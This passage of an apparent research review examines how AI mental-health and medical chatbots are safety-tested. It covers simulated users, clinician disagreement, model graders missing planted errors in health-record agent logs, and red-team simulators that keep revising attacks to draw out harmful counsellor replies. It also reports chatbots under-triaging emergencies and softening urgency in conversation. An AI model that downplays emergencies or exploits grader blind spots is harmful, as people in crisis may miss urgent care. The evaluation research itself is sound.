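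Compared with individual clinicians, GPT-4o underestimated harm in 4.5% of verdicts and overestimated it in 3.9%. Its agreement with the majority was highest, at 0.92, when the chatbot being graded was also GPT-4o, and lowest, at 0.71, for Gemini 3. GPT-4o may have favoured its own answers, or those answers may have been easier to judge, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about them. Running a grader again does not expose such errors, because each of the four graders gave nearly the same verdicts over five runs, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98.

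Agreement between the grader and clinicians was better for users at imminent risk and for users who disclosed a lot, but Bentley and colleagues advise caution because the groups were small. Another problem is that they sorted the conversations by the risk clinicians saw, not the risk in the prompt. If a model softened an "immediate" profile or hid the danger well, the conversation moved to a lower-risk group. The top group was left with cases that clinicians had recognised as emergencies from the text, and a grader reading the same text would probably recognise them too. Good agreement in that group therefore does not rule out poor agreement on severe cases that are hard to spot.

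### Why a model might soften a role

Safety training teaches models to be helpful, honest and considerate, which may make them worse at playing people who are none of these. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this on 800 fictional characters, split evenly among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. In their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, a model receives a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

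Language models rated the performances. A rater listed each point where the performance contradicted the character and gave it a deduction from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was then

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T,

where D is the sum of the deductions, D_m is the largest one and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term is a bonus for longer performances, which offer more opportunities for mistakes. A performance of six turns with deductions of 3 and 2 would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

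The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than outright evil. The decline is consistent across most models, but it is not large. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, about as much as a score would fall with one extra deduction point or four fewer speaking turns.

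The kind of mistake may matter more than its size. Given a scene in which two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept the characters guarded and calculating. Claude's version was cruder but no milder. If a generator made the same mistake when writing a suicidal user who hides his intentions, the user would state them openly and the test would become easier.

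Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and some of their results fit that explanation. The four Claude entries, which they describe as highly safety-aligned, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. But Qwen3-Max came last and DeepSeek-V3 second to last, and neither is known for especially strict safety training. The study also compared different models, not the same model before and after such training. The results for character traits are mixed too. Negative traits had higher average penalties than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), yet loyal heroes lost slightly more points than manipulative villains. The raters were also language models, so they may have the same blind spots as the models they rated, or mark down a good performance because the character is a villain.

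Even a solid result about villains would be only indirect evidence about how models portray users at risk. Someone in despair is not malicious, and safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid portraying sadness. A model may also remember a famous character from the novel, but it has only a profile to work from when it simulates a user. The closest link is concealment, because deceit was among the traits that models played worst in villains, and a person hiding a suicide plan also has to mislead others. The findings apply more directly to tests with malicious users, such as a stalker who poses as a worried relative.

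Ordinary chatbot habits, rather than moral conflict, could explain some of the softening. In early versions of VERA-MH, Belli and colleagues found that the simulated users wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time, exchanged pleasantries and thanked the chatbot profusely. AI assistants tend to write this way, and the style could easily make a desperate person seem calmer.

### Simulated patients and human actors

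The best check would compare simulated users with real people in distress, but that raises the same ethical and privacy problems that lead developers to use simulations. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) used psychiatrists as actors instead. It tested how two versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one trained on simulated patients and one not, conducted a first psychiatric interview. In each of 60 scenarios, both versions interviewed a psychiatrist playing the patient and a simulated patient with the same story. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all the interviews on a scale from 0 to 1.

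Both versions scored higher with the simulated patients than with the psychiatrists, the trained model by 0.23 and the untrained one by 0.10, so the apparent benefit of the training grew from 0.21 to 0.34. The trained model had practised on this simulator, which could explain its larger increase. The untrained model's increase suggests that the simulated patients were easier to interview, since it had not practised on them.

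The simulated patients may have revealed information sooner than the psychiatrists did. The trained model needed a median of 16 turns with a simulated patient and 60 with a psychiatrist. The psychiatrists decided at each turn whether the interviewer had earned the next important fact, and the simulator was supposed to do the same. But the untrained model's median was 8 turns in both settings, so a difference in openness cannot be the whole explanation.

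The simulation got the direction right, since the trained model did better in every category of the clinical assessment. But it revealed almost nothing about which kinds of patient had benefited. The scenario-by-scenario correlation between the improvements in the two settings was only 0.14, with a margin of error that includes zero. The clinical assessment also had a limitation, because psychiatrists played the patients and may have presented an illness more clearly than someone who has it.

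### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

One remedy is to write down what the user is hiding. Schmidgall and colleagues created 256 scenarios, each with a harmless-sounding complaint, the dangerous facts behind it, the tactics the patient will use under pressure and a checklist for the grader. They drew on two lists, one of clinical risks and one of skills for handling difficult conversations. Expert panels had revised and voted on both lists over two rounds. The untrained model under-triaged 30.5% of the scenarios and the trained one 12.9%. Many of the trained model's failures involved a crisis hidden behind physical complaints, such as when the patient mentioned access to lethal means in the middle of a routine medical story.

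Such a script separates how much danger the patient is in from how much the patient reveals, which the VERA-MH ratings could not do. It also fixes the right answer in advance. That helps only if the simulator gives the hints in the script. If it reveals too little, a competent target will fail a case that no clinician could have solved, and its measured under-triage rate will be too high. The expert panels approved the lists of risks and skills, and 54 psychiatrists reviewed a separate set of 127 ordinary interview scenarios. Both reviews took place before the simulator produced any dialogue, so they cannot show how well it followed the scripts.

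The developers of VERA-MH chose to improve the profiles. Belli and colleagues describe a later version with 100 personas instead of ten. Clinicians set quotas of 30 each for high, medium and low risk and 10 for no risk, and most of the other characteristics came from a random draw. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 added biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the finished list. To make the conversations more natural, the developers told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many now end the conversation in apparent frustration. The developers also had the simulated users remember their own earlier statements, which seems to have made them less repetitive, according to Bentley and colleagues.

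These changes should produce more varied and less polite users. The clinicians' final check did not test whether the users now show the intended level of risk, because it covered the personas and not the conversations. The 71.6% and 36.5% figures describe the earlier version, and a new match rate would not be directly comparable with them because the quotas stop at "high" and have no separate level for immediate danger.

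In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated patients from mental-health posts on Reddit to test a safety system developed by their employer, Sword Health. The posts supplied the stories and about half of the personal details. Some patients state the danger explicitly, some only hint at it and others reveal it gradually. Five psychologists labelled the conversations turn by turn, so the correct labels were based on the finished text rather than on the request that produced it.

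This time, any drift was towards more risk. The researchers drew equal numbers of stories about self-harm, harm to others and no risk, so roughly 220 of the 662 conversations should have been safe, but only 163 were safe according to the psychologists' combined labels. The most likely explanation is that a conversation counted as unsafe if even one psychologist flagged one turn. Some patients who were meant to be safe may also have said something worrying.

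Labelling the finished text does not fix cases that have become too easy. Reddit posts are a biased starting point for cases about guarded users, because the people who wrote them had already decided to tell someone. Areias and colleagues expect real people in a crisis to be more ambiguous and inconsistent than their simulated patients.

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate remedy, tries to model why a patient behaves in a certain way. It represents each patient as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events that affect one another. For instance, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and then anxiety. One model builds the network from a profile, and a second model plays the patient. Some of the connections are hidden at first but can surface during the conversation. In training,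 the first model tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation alone, and the second is trained to favour conversations that make a good reconstruction possible.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each held 15-minute interviews with a SimAI patient and three patients from older simulators. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. It scored 3.87 for staying consistently in role, while the best of the older simulators scored 4.47. In an automatic comparison, it also followed the written profile slightly less closely than two of the three older simulators.

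That trade-off may suit therapist training, since real patients are inconsistent. In a safety test, though, a lifelike patient who strays from the profile can end up in the wrong stratum. SimAI's patients varied more than the others across repeated runs of the same short profile, and their advantage was especially large on questions about risk. Unless the profile fixes the level of risk, two runs of it could call for different responses from the target. The training method could also make patients less likely to conceal things, because it rewards conversations that let another model infer what is going on in the patient's mind. Li and colleagues state that the ratings do not show that the networks match what drives real patients, and that any safety result depends on the simulator's validity.

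## Clinician agreement studies: do experts agree least on the severe cases?

Clinicians' ratings have so far been the standard for checking generators and graders, but clinicians disagree with one another. If they disagree most about severe cases, the standard is least reliable for the cases that matter most in a safety test. The evidence looks contradictory. Doctors who rated how urgently patients needed care agreed most on emergencies, but psychiatrists who rated chatbots' answers disagreed more about suicide than about attention disorders.

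### Agreement on how urgent a case is

*One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 28 combinations of an illness and a risk, such as psychosis and violence towards others, the model wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency. The requested level became the intended label. A second copy of the model turned each case summary into a message from the patient or a relative, and the chatbots had to choose its level of urgency.

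Fifty doctors rated the case summaries on the same scale, with at least five ratings per case. Two doctors rating the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.502. Weilnhammer and colleagues called the consensus clear if at least 75% of the doctors chose the same level, which happened in 62 cases. In another 48, nearly all the ratings fell on two neighbouring levels, and the last two cases fitted neither description. The clear cases were mostly at the two ends of the scale.

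| Intended level | Cases | Clear consensus among doctors | Consensus same as intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine care | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| B: assessment within a week | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| C: assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 28 | 9 | 4 |
| D: emergency care now | 28 | 24 | 24 |

The spread of the ratings follows the same pattern. Entropy, a measure of spread, is zero if all the doctors choose the same level and one bit if they split evenly between two levels. It averaged 0.32 bits for emergencies and 0.54 for routine cases, but 0.96 for level B and 0.93 for level C.

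On this task, experts agreed most about the severe cases, and the generator's labels were also most accurate there. The labels were less accurate one level down, at level C. At least 75% of the doctors considered five of the level-C cases to be emergencies, and they moved five level-B cases up to C. They never reached a clear consensus that a case was less severe than intended. In the VERA-MH conversations, the mismatches were toward lower severity. A model playing a suicidal user can make the user seem less at risk than intended, whereas a case summary lists the facts. The doctors may also have rated cases higher out of caution because they could not examine the patients.

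The five mislabelled emergencies lowered the measured under-triage rate. By the intended labels, the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). On the cases that doctors clearly called emergencies, they under-triaged 35 of 430 (8.1%). The rate was only 4.8% (17 of 355) where the doctors and the generator agreed, so the five disputed cases account for 18 misses in 75 trials, or 24%. The faulty labels meant that those 18 misses were scored as correct and the other 57 answers, which correctly advised emergency care, as over-triage. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they may be less obvious emergencies than the others.

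The doctors were not specialists in psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the doctors spent about 1.7 minutes on each case. Only 12 gave an identifiable specialty, one of whom was a psychiatrist. Some of the disagreement at the middle levels could therefore come from inexperience, and a panel of psychiatrists might draw the line between "within a week" and "within 48 hours" more consistently.

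### Obvious emergencies

Doctors agree well on emergencies partly because level D is the top of the scale. A doctor who is unsure about a level-C case can rate it higher or lower, but one who is unsure about a level-D case can only rate it lower. Serious and catastrophic emergencies also get the same label.

The cases were also meant to be clear. The generator had to include facts that justified the level and explain why a higher or lower one would not fit. The model that wrote the messages had to keep every detail that could affect the urgency, and the typical message was 564 words long. Few people in a crisis explain themselves so thoroughly, and the widower who is giving away his dog does not, so agreement on these cases is evidence about severe emergencies that are well described.

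Weilnhammer and colleagues checked whether the results depended on Claude's way of writing by having GPT-5.4 write a second set of messages. The change made little difference to the chatbots' accuracy, which shifted by 0.8 percentage points across 1,417 paired trials, with a margin of error that includes zero. Chatbots did not clearly do better on messages from their own company's model, although the data could not rule out a difference of several points. The swap did not test the cases or their labels, because both sets of messages came from the same summaries by Claude and kept the same levels.

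The emergencies that chatbots missed mostly lacked a textbook warning sign. All 23 misses came from nine cases. In the worst of these, a patient with panic disorder had eaten too little for five days, had hardly slept and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, typically because there was no suicide plan, psychosis or physical collapse. Seven of the nine cases, with 20 of the misses, followed this pattern. The chatbots noted that the person could no longer cope, but often cited the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to call it an emergency. A grader that looks for the same signs would probably approve these answers.

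Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* and concluded that chatbots have a similar weakness: they match experts adequately at the extremes of risk but fail to distinguish the levels between. In the largest study, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions to three chatbots 100 times each. All three refused to answer the very-high-risk questions, and two always answered the very-low-risk ones, but none distinguished meaningfully between the intermediate levels.

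However, another study in the same review is hard to reconcile with adequate performance at the extremes. In Lauderdale and colleagues' study of veterans, chatbots rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did and the least acute cases higher. The results may differ partly because McBain and colleagues used single questions whose danger is plain from the wording, while a veteran's case history has to be weighed as a whole.

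### What physicians disputed in AcuityBench

The results are less clear when cases come from several sources. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 914 cases from five public datasets, including real posts from a medical forum on Reddit. It kept existing labels for 247 cases, and five emergency physicians rated each of the other 667. The four levels were home care, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Physicians could choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable.

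For each pair of physicians, Linzmayer and colleagues squared the number of levels between the two ratings. They called a case ambiguous if the average over all pairs was above 0.75. This is a generous definition of agreement. If three physicians choose "within 48 hours" and two choose "emergency", the average is 0.6 and the case is not considered ambiguous. A case could be ambiguous only if at least two physicians' ratings were two or more levels apart.

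Even so, 217 of the 667 cases (33%) were ambiguous. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.041, barely better than chance, but that figure is not very informative by itself because Linzmayer and colleagues had selected these cases because raters disagreed on them. Alpha was 0.863 for the other 450 cases and 0.545 for all 667. The overall figure is the one to compare with other studies.

The share of ambiguous cases also varied with urgency. The table gives it for the 456 cases whose median rating was a single level.

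| Median rating | Cases rated | Ambiguous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 85 | 31 | 36% |
| Doctor within weeks | 132 | 30 | 23% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 119 | 57 | 48% |
| Emergency department now | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Emergencies again have the best agreement, partly because the table classifies each case by its median rating. If the five ratings are home, weeks, 48 hours, emergency and emergency, the median is "48 hours", so a case that two physicians would send to hospital at once appears as a disputed case of a lower level. In 70 of the ambiguous cases, one physician chose home care and another the emergency department, and at least 46 of those have a median below "emergency". Physicians agree much less about cases that might be emergencies than about those they jointly recognise as emergencies, and it is in these uncertain cases that a wrong answer is both likely and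 dangerous.

The results of Weilnhammer and colleagues do not have this flaw when the cases are sorted by intended level, because a generator assigns that level before any doctor sees the text. Their weakness is the clarity of the cases.

Real messages may cause more disagreement than invented ones. Of the Reddit posts, 37% were ambiguous, compared with 30% of a set of synthetic messages to doctors and 27% of the conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, describes HealthBench's conversations as largely model-generated.

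But Linzmayer and colleagues had first removed 68 HealthBench conversations that were too vague to rate, one of which said only that an infant had been crying for two hours. They removed no Reddit posts. If those 68 had counted as ambiguous, the ambiguous share of HealthBench would have been 43%, higher than Reddit's. The filter could therefore explain the difference between real and model-written cases. Vague messages are also common in real life, and a chatbot has to respond to them even when a physician couldn't assign a level.

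### The same case, answered in conversation

AcuityBench also measures separately how well models identify a case's urgency and how well they communicate it to the patient. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models the 527 cases with a single agreed urgency level. In one version, the models picked a level from the list. In the other, they wrote an ordinary reply, and GPT-4.1 judged which level it conveyed.

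Under-triage rose in all 12 models when they replied in conversation instead of choosing from a list, from an average of 12% to 24%, while over-triage fell from 18% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model when choosing from the list, went from 7% under-triage to about 25%. When a model's two answers differed, the conversational one conveyed lower urgency 91% of the time on average. For emergencies, a typical conversational reply first suggested calling a doctor or visiting urgent care and mentioned the emergency department only further down.

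Some of the increase may come from the rubric, which requires a clear and direct referral to emergency care as a main recommendation, though a worried patient might act on a warning in the last paragraph. Two of the researchers applied the same rubric to 132 replies and agreed on 73.3% of those both could classify. GPT-4.1's ratings matched theirs 74.8% and 83.8% of the time, so it seems to have applied the rubric about as consistently as a person. These agreement rates don't measure how patients would understand the replies.

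For a safety test, this means that people can all agree on a severe case's label and still disagree about the verdict on the answer.

### Agreement on how good an answer is

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four chatbots to invented mental-health messages. The researchers varied the severity of each message and how directly the user described the problem. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy, and "boundaries" (how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and refers the user to a professional).

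Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. The coefficient ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging their scores raises the pooled figure to 0.525, which is still only fair.

Disagreement was greatest on the dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67.

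| Harm the answer might cause | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal ideation | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Supporting continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviours | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, although hallucinations rank first in their results. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD, 0.137 points, is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Severity made even less difference, with an average distance of 0.552 for severe cases, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.512 for mild ones. Disagreement seems to depend more on the topic than on how ill the user is.

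These averages cover all eight qualities, most of which are not about danger. Averaged over the four chatbots, the distance was about 0.77 for boundaries, but 0.48 for the severity of harm and 0.47 for its likelihood. The psychiatrists disagreed most about disclaimers and referrals. So the study does not establish that they disagreed most about whether an answer to a suicidal user was dangerous.

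Even so, the reliability of the harm scores was low, at 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood. A lack of variety in the answers may partly explain this. On both harm scales, a 5 means the answer is safe. The strictest psychiatrist, Rater C, gave average scores of 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three. By the study's own rubric, these scores mean that Rater C saw almost no potential for harm, although Jafari and colleagues interpret them as a sign that Rater C saw the most. If most of the answers were harmless, they were probably too similar to produce a high intraclass correlation.

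### Whether the form of the question matters

The simplest explanation for the clash is that these groups were answering different questions. When a patient has a knife and a named victim, the urgency is obvious, but there may be several defensible ways to reply. One psychiatrist wants the chatbot to give only a crisis number, while another worries that such a cold reply will end the conversation. With an ADHD question, neither approach is likely to do much harm. That would explain why urgency is easier to judge in severe cases, while the quality of a reply is harder to judge.

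Judging answers instead of cases does not explain the second study's low overall agreement, because people can agree fairly well about answers. In AcuityBench, the two researchers agreed more often about the urgency of a reply (73.3%) than the doctors in the first study did about the urgency of a case (63.1%). OpenAI's experts, who also judged answers, agreed 71–77% of the time.

The rating format probably also affects how much clinicians agree. Clinicians who used VERA-MH's structured rubric reached an alpha of 0.77, though they all worked for one company and judged only conversations about suicide risk. When a rubric item is whether the chatbot checked for suicidal intent, raters can look for that in the text, whereas a five-point empathy scale leaves each of them to decide what counts and how much.

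The boundaries scale shows how a broad item can create disagreement. Rater C gave a high score only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The rubric defines a score of 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but refers the user to a doctor and diagnoses nothing fits only half of that description, and it doesn't fully fit any other score. If the psychiatrists had instead answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the referral, they would probably have agreed almost perfectly on the facts and could then have debated which fact matters more.

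Yes-or-no questions are not enough by themselves to ensure agreement. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, and each is either met or not met. HealthBench's validation data consist of 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 answers, or about two per answer, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.709 on a scale that weights "met" and "not met" equally and on which random guessing scores at most 0.5.

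That figure combines the grader's mistakes with the physicians' own differences, since no grader can agree with two physicians who contradict each other. In the CSEDB test described earlier, physicians' agreement with one another was only 0.625 on the same kind of scale. A yes-or-no criterion such as "explains the risk adequately" leaves as much to judgment as a five-point scale does. The physicians may also have been judging harder medical questions, so the comparison with VERA-MH is only suggestive.

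### Error, missing facts or different philosophies

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists in their study disagreed on principle. In interviews after the rating, one psychiatrist said they prioritized avoiding harm, another the user's willingness to seek help, and the third the user's cultural background. On this view, more training would not bring the scores together, because each psychiatrist is correctly applying a coherent philosophy.

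The raters had consistent scoring habits. Rater A averaged 4.19 and Rater C averaged 3.64, and A scored an answer higher than C more than three times as often as the reverse. Random slips would not produce such a lopsided pattern. But the raters did not necessarily hold different philosophies, since some people mark more strictly than others.

A difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha, so the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries may not reflect a clash of principles, even though it looks more like one than any other statistic does. Jafari and colleagues describe it as disagreement worse than chance. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, so the squared difference between them is always 4. Among pairs of scores drawn at random from the combined pool, half are identical and half differ by 2, so the expected squared difference is 2. Alpha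 is then 1 − 4/2 = −1, although the raters never contradicted each other about which answer was better.

Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%). Jafari and colleagues point out that Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but that is close to Rater C's rate across all answers.

Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study could not separate differences in philosophy from ordinary inconsistency. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters may be variation in how a single rater would score the same answer on different days. Each philosophy was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so the study could not separate the effects of outlook, strictness and experience. People who explain their scores afterwards may make them sound more coherent than they were at the time. The interviews make it plausible that some of the disagreement is principled, especially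 about disclaimers, but not that most of it is.

AcuityBench points to another cause of disagreement, that the text often lacks the one fact that would settle the rating. Linzmayer and colleagues selected 20 cases in which the physicians' ratings were as far apart as possible and GPT-5.4 had changed its label after seeing those ratings. An emergency physician from outside the panel then labelled each case and described the uncertainty in it. The physician's label matched the panel's median in only 6 cases and GPT-5.4's revised label in 10. Yet the physician rated GPT-5.4's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case, including the 10 where their labels differed.

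In one of these cases, someone had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. The physician and the model both identified the missing fact, which was whether the pupils had been unequal before the injury. The physician assumed the worst and recommended the emergency department, while the model recommended home care. One more sentence from the patient would have resolved any difference of medical opinion. With a single reviewer and 20 unusual cases, the result is only an illustration, but it suggests a practical test, which is to add the missing fact and see whether the experts agree. If they do, the original case was incomplete, and if they still disagree, they may have different priorities.

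The two situations call for different remedies. An incomplete case can still be useful if the correct response is to ask for the missing information, but a single-answer test that forbids follow-up questions can't measure whether a model does so. Both urgency tests had this limitation. AcuityBench forced a choice from four letters, and the other test instructed models not to ask questions when choosing a level.

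### Safety rates without a single correct label

If experts disagree for good reasons, sensitivity and specificity have no single true value, because they depend on whose judgment defines an unsafe answer. If a score of 3 or more on boundaries counts as a pass, all 360 answers in the psychiatrists' study pass by Rater A's scores, and at most 28 (8%) pass by Rater C's. Averaging the two would give a pass rate that neither psychiatrist would defend, which supports Jafari and colleagues' view that averaging is a policy choice.

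The rule for combining clinicians' verdicts can matter as much as the grader. Imagine that three clinicians review 100 answers to suicidal users. All three consider 10 answers unsafe, two consider another 5 unsafe, and one considers another 15 unsafe. The failure rate is 10% if the verdict has to be unanimous, 15% by majority and 30% if one objection is enough. A grader that reproduces the majority verdict perfectly has a sensitivity of 100% under the majority rule but 50% if one objection is enough. Real studies use different rules. The VERA-MH validation compared graders with the clinicians' majority, while Sword Health's researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if one psychologist flagged one turn.

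The stricter rule is defensible for the severe cases because missing a real danger does more harm than giving an unnecessary warning. But under that rule, a single very strict rater can determine the entire result, as Rater C would on boundaries. Publishing the rate under each rule, along with the clinicians' agreement, shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

Disputed cases need similar care. Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring levels when doctors were split between them. That is fair to the chatbots, but it doubles the score expected from guessing, from 25% to 50%. Linzmayer and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their accuracy figures and analysed them separately. A developer who drops them altogether would lose the 70 cases in which physicians' advice ranged from staying at home to going to hospital at once. The remaining emergencies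 would be the easy ones, so the measured failure rate would probably fall even if the model being tested had not changed.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their approach before they start, that researchers keep each expert's ratings instead of merging them, and that strong disagreement trigger human review or more cautious behaviour. Having experts declare their approach in advance would also test the paper's theory better than interviewing them afterwards. If psychiatrists with the same declared approach agreed with each other no more than those with different approaches did, philosophy could not be the main cause of the disagreement.

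Language models are a poor substitute for this process because they don't reproduce the experts' disagreement. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled 15 answers per case from three leading models. In 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, one label received a majority of those answers, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. The models also leaned towards higher urgency by about a third of a level. A developer who looks for disputed cases by asking a model several times would therefore miss most of them.

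A model used to settle the disputes may also downgrade emergencies. Linzmayer and colleagues took 20 cases that every physician had called an emergency and 20 that every physician had thought suitable for home care. They showed GPT-5.4 each case with false ratings that suggested the panel had been deeply divided. It kept the right label for 18 of the home-care cases but only 14 of the emergencies, downgrading five to "within 48 hours" and one to home care. Some of those errors might have occurred without the false ratings, and the samples are small.

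## Grader studies: do model graders catch the worst responses?

When a grader disagrees with a clinician, it can be hard to tell which of them is wrong, because clinicians also disagree with one another. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting one mistake in a correct piece of work and counting how often the grader catches it.

### Planted errors in medical records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that use electronic health records. The agents look up lab results and order drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri took 193 correct trajectories, which are full logs of an agent's steps and final answer, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of error. In some copies the agent orders ten times the right dose, and in others it skips a lab test required before a drug order.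 Six open-weight models graded the correct and faulty versions separately.

The main score, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty trajectories that a grader flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A grader that calls every trajectory unsafe catches all 416 errors but scores zero, because it also flags every correct original.

The table shows how the six graders did on average with different amounts of evidence. The middle column covers only errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, about three-quarters of all errors.

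| What the graders saw | Correct trajectories flagged | Paired discrimination | Most severe errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 56% | −0.01 | 11% |
| The agent's actions as well | 44% | 0.49 | 0% |
| The record system's replies and the agent's reasoning as well | 8% | 0.80 | 8% |

In the first row, the grader cannot tell the faulty version from the original because it sees the same text for both. Ghafouri does not explain why the graders flagged so many correct trajectories. Judging by the other rows, they seem to have marked many answers unsafe when they could not confirm that the answers were safe. For example, an order for potassium can be right or dangerous depending on a lab result, and a grader that sees only "potassium ordered" cannot check that result. Seeing the agent's actions helped a little, but false alarms fell below 10% only when the graders could also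 see the replies from the record system, which contain the lab values.

None of the 12 most severe errors changed the final answer, so the graders in the first row could not see them. These graders still flagged 89% of them (last column), which would look like good sensitivity to severe errors. But the originals looked identical to these graders, so they must have flagged those about as often. A sensitivity figure for severe failures therefore means little without the false-alarm rate on similar safe cases.

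Five of the six graders caught all 12 severe errors when given the full trajectory and instructed to check every step. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, was the only one with medical training, and it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, missed none.

The graders' paired discrimination was 0.16 higher on the most severe errors than on the rest. But most of the severe errors were wrong doses, which graders also catch easily at lower severity. Ghafouri assigned the severity levels by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. There were also only 12 of the most severe errors, so a grader that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of up to 22% (95% confidence limit).

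### What a rule-based checker adds

Ghafouri also wrote a conventional program that checks trajectories against fixed rules. It has access to the full health record and checks, for example, that the agent has the right patient and looked up the lab result before placing an order.

| Planted error | Cases | Caught by a majority of graders | Caught by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
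| Wrong dose | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 85% | 100% |
| Lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 416 | 87% | 71% |

Together, the graders and the checker caught 97% of the errors. In seven of the eight rows, one or the other caught every error, so the dozen or so that escaped both must all be misreported values.

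The 97% is probably optimistic. The same researcher designed the errors and the rules, and the rules cover most of the error types. The checker also could not raise a false alarm on the correct trajectories, because Ghafouri had kept only those that passed it. And many safety tests have no equivalent of a missing lab lookup, which a program can detect by checking the order of steps. They depend on judgments that a program can't easily check, such as whether a chatbot should have asked the widower how he was.

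A grader can notice a misreported value and still pass the response. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts, and nine of the explanations acknowledged that the agent's value contradicted the record. A rubric that always counts such a contradiction as a failure might fix some of these cases. Hiding the agent's reasoning from graders might also help, since graders that saw it were worse at catching misreported values, by 0.18.

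### Agreement with clinicians

Planted errors are more clear-cut than real failures, so most studies compare graders with human experts. Few report what share of severe failures the graders catch. One exception is the VERA-MH validation, in which graders matched 77% to 85% of the experts' high-harm verdicts.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) tested AI counsellors with simulated clients who try to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4o mini played the client, revised the attacks that failed and graded the results from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). Two experts also judged whether 100 of the dialogues were harmful. The grader agreed with them 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, depending on whether it was compared with the first expert, the second or both combined. It flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues the experts judged harmful, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it reliably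 detects harmful replies.

However, kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts, which explain the low kappa.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogues | 82 | 67 | 62 |
| Caught by the grader | 75 (91.5%) | 63 (94.0%) | 59 (95.2%) |
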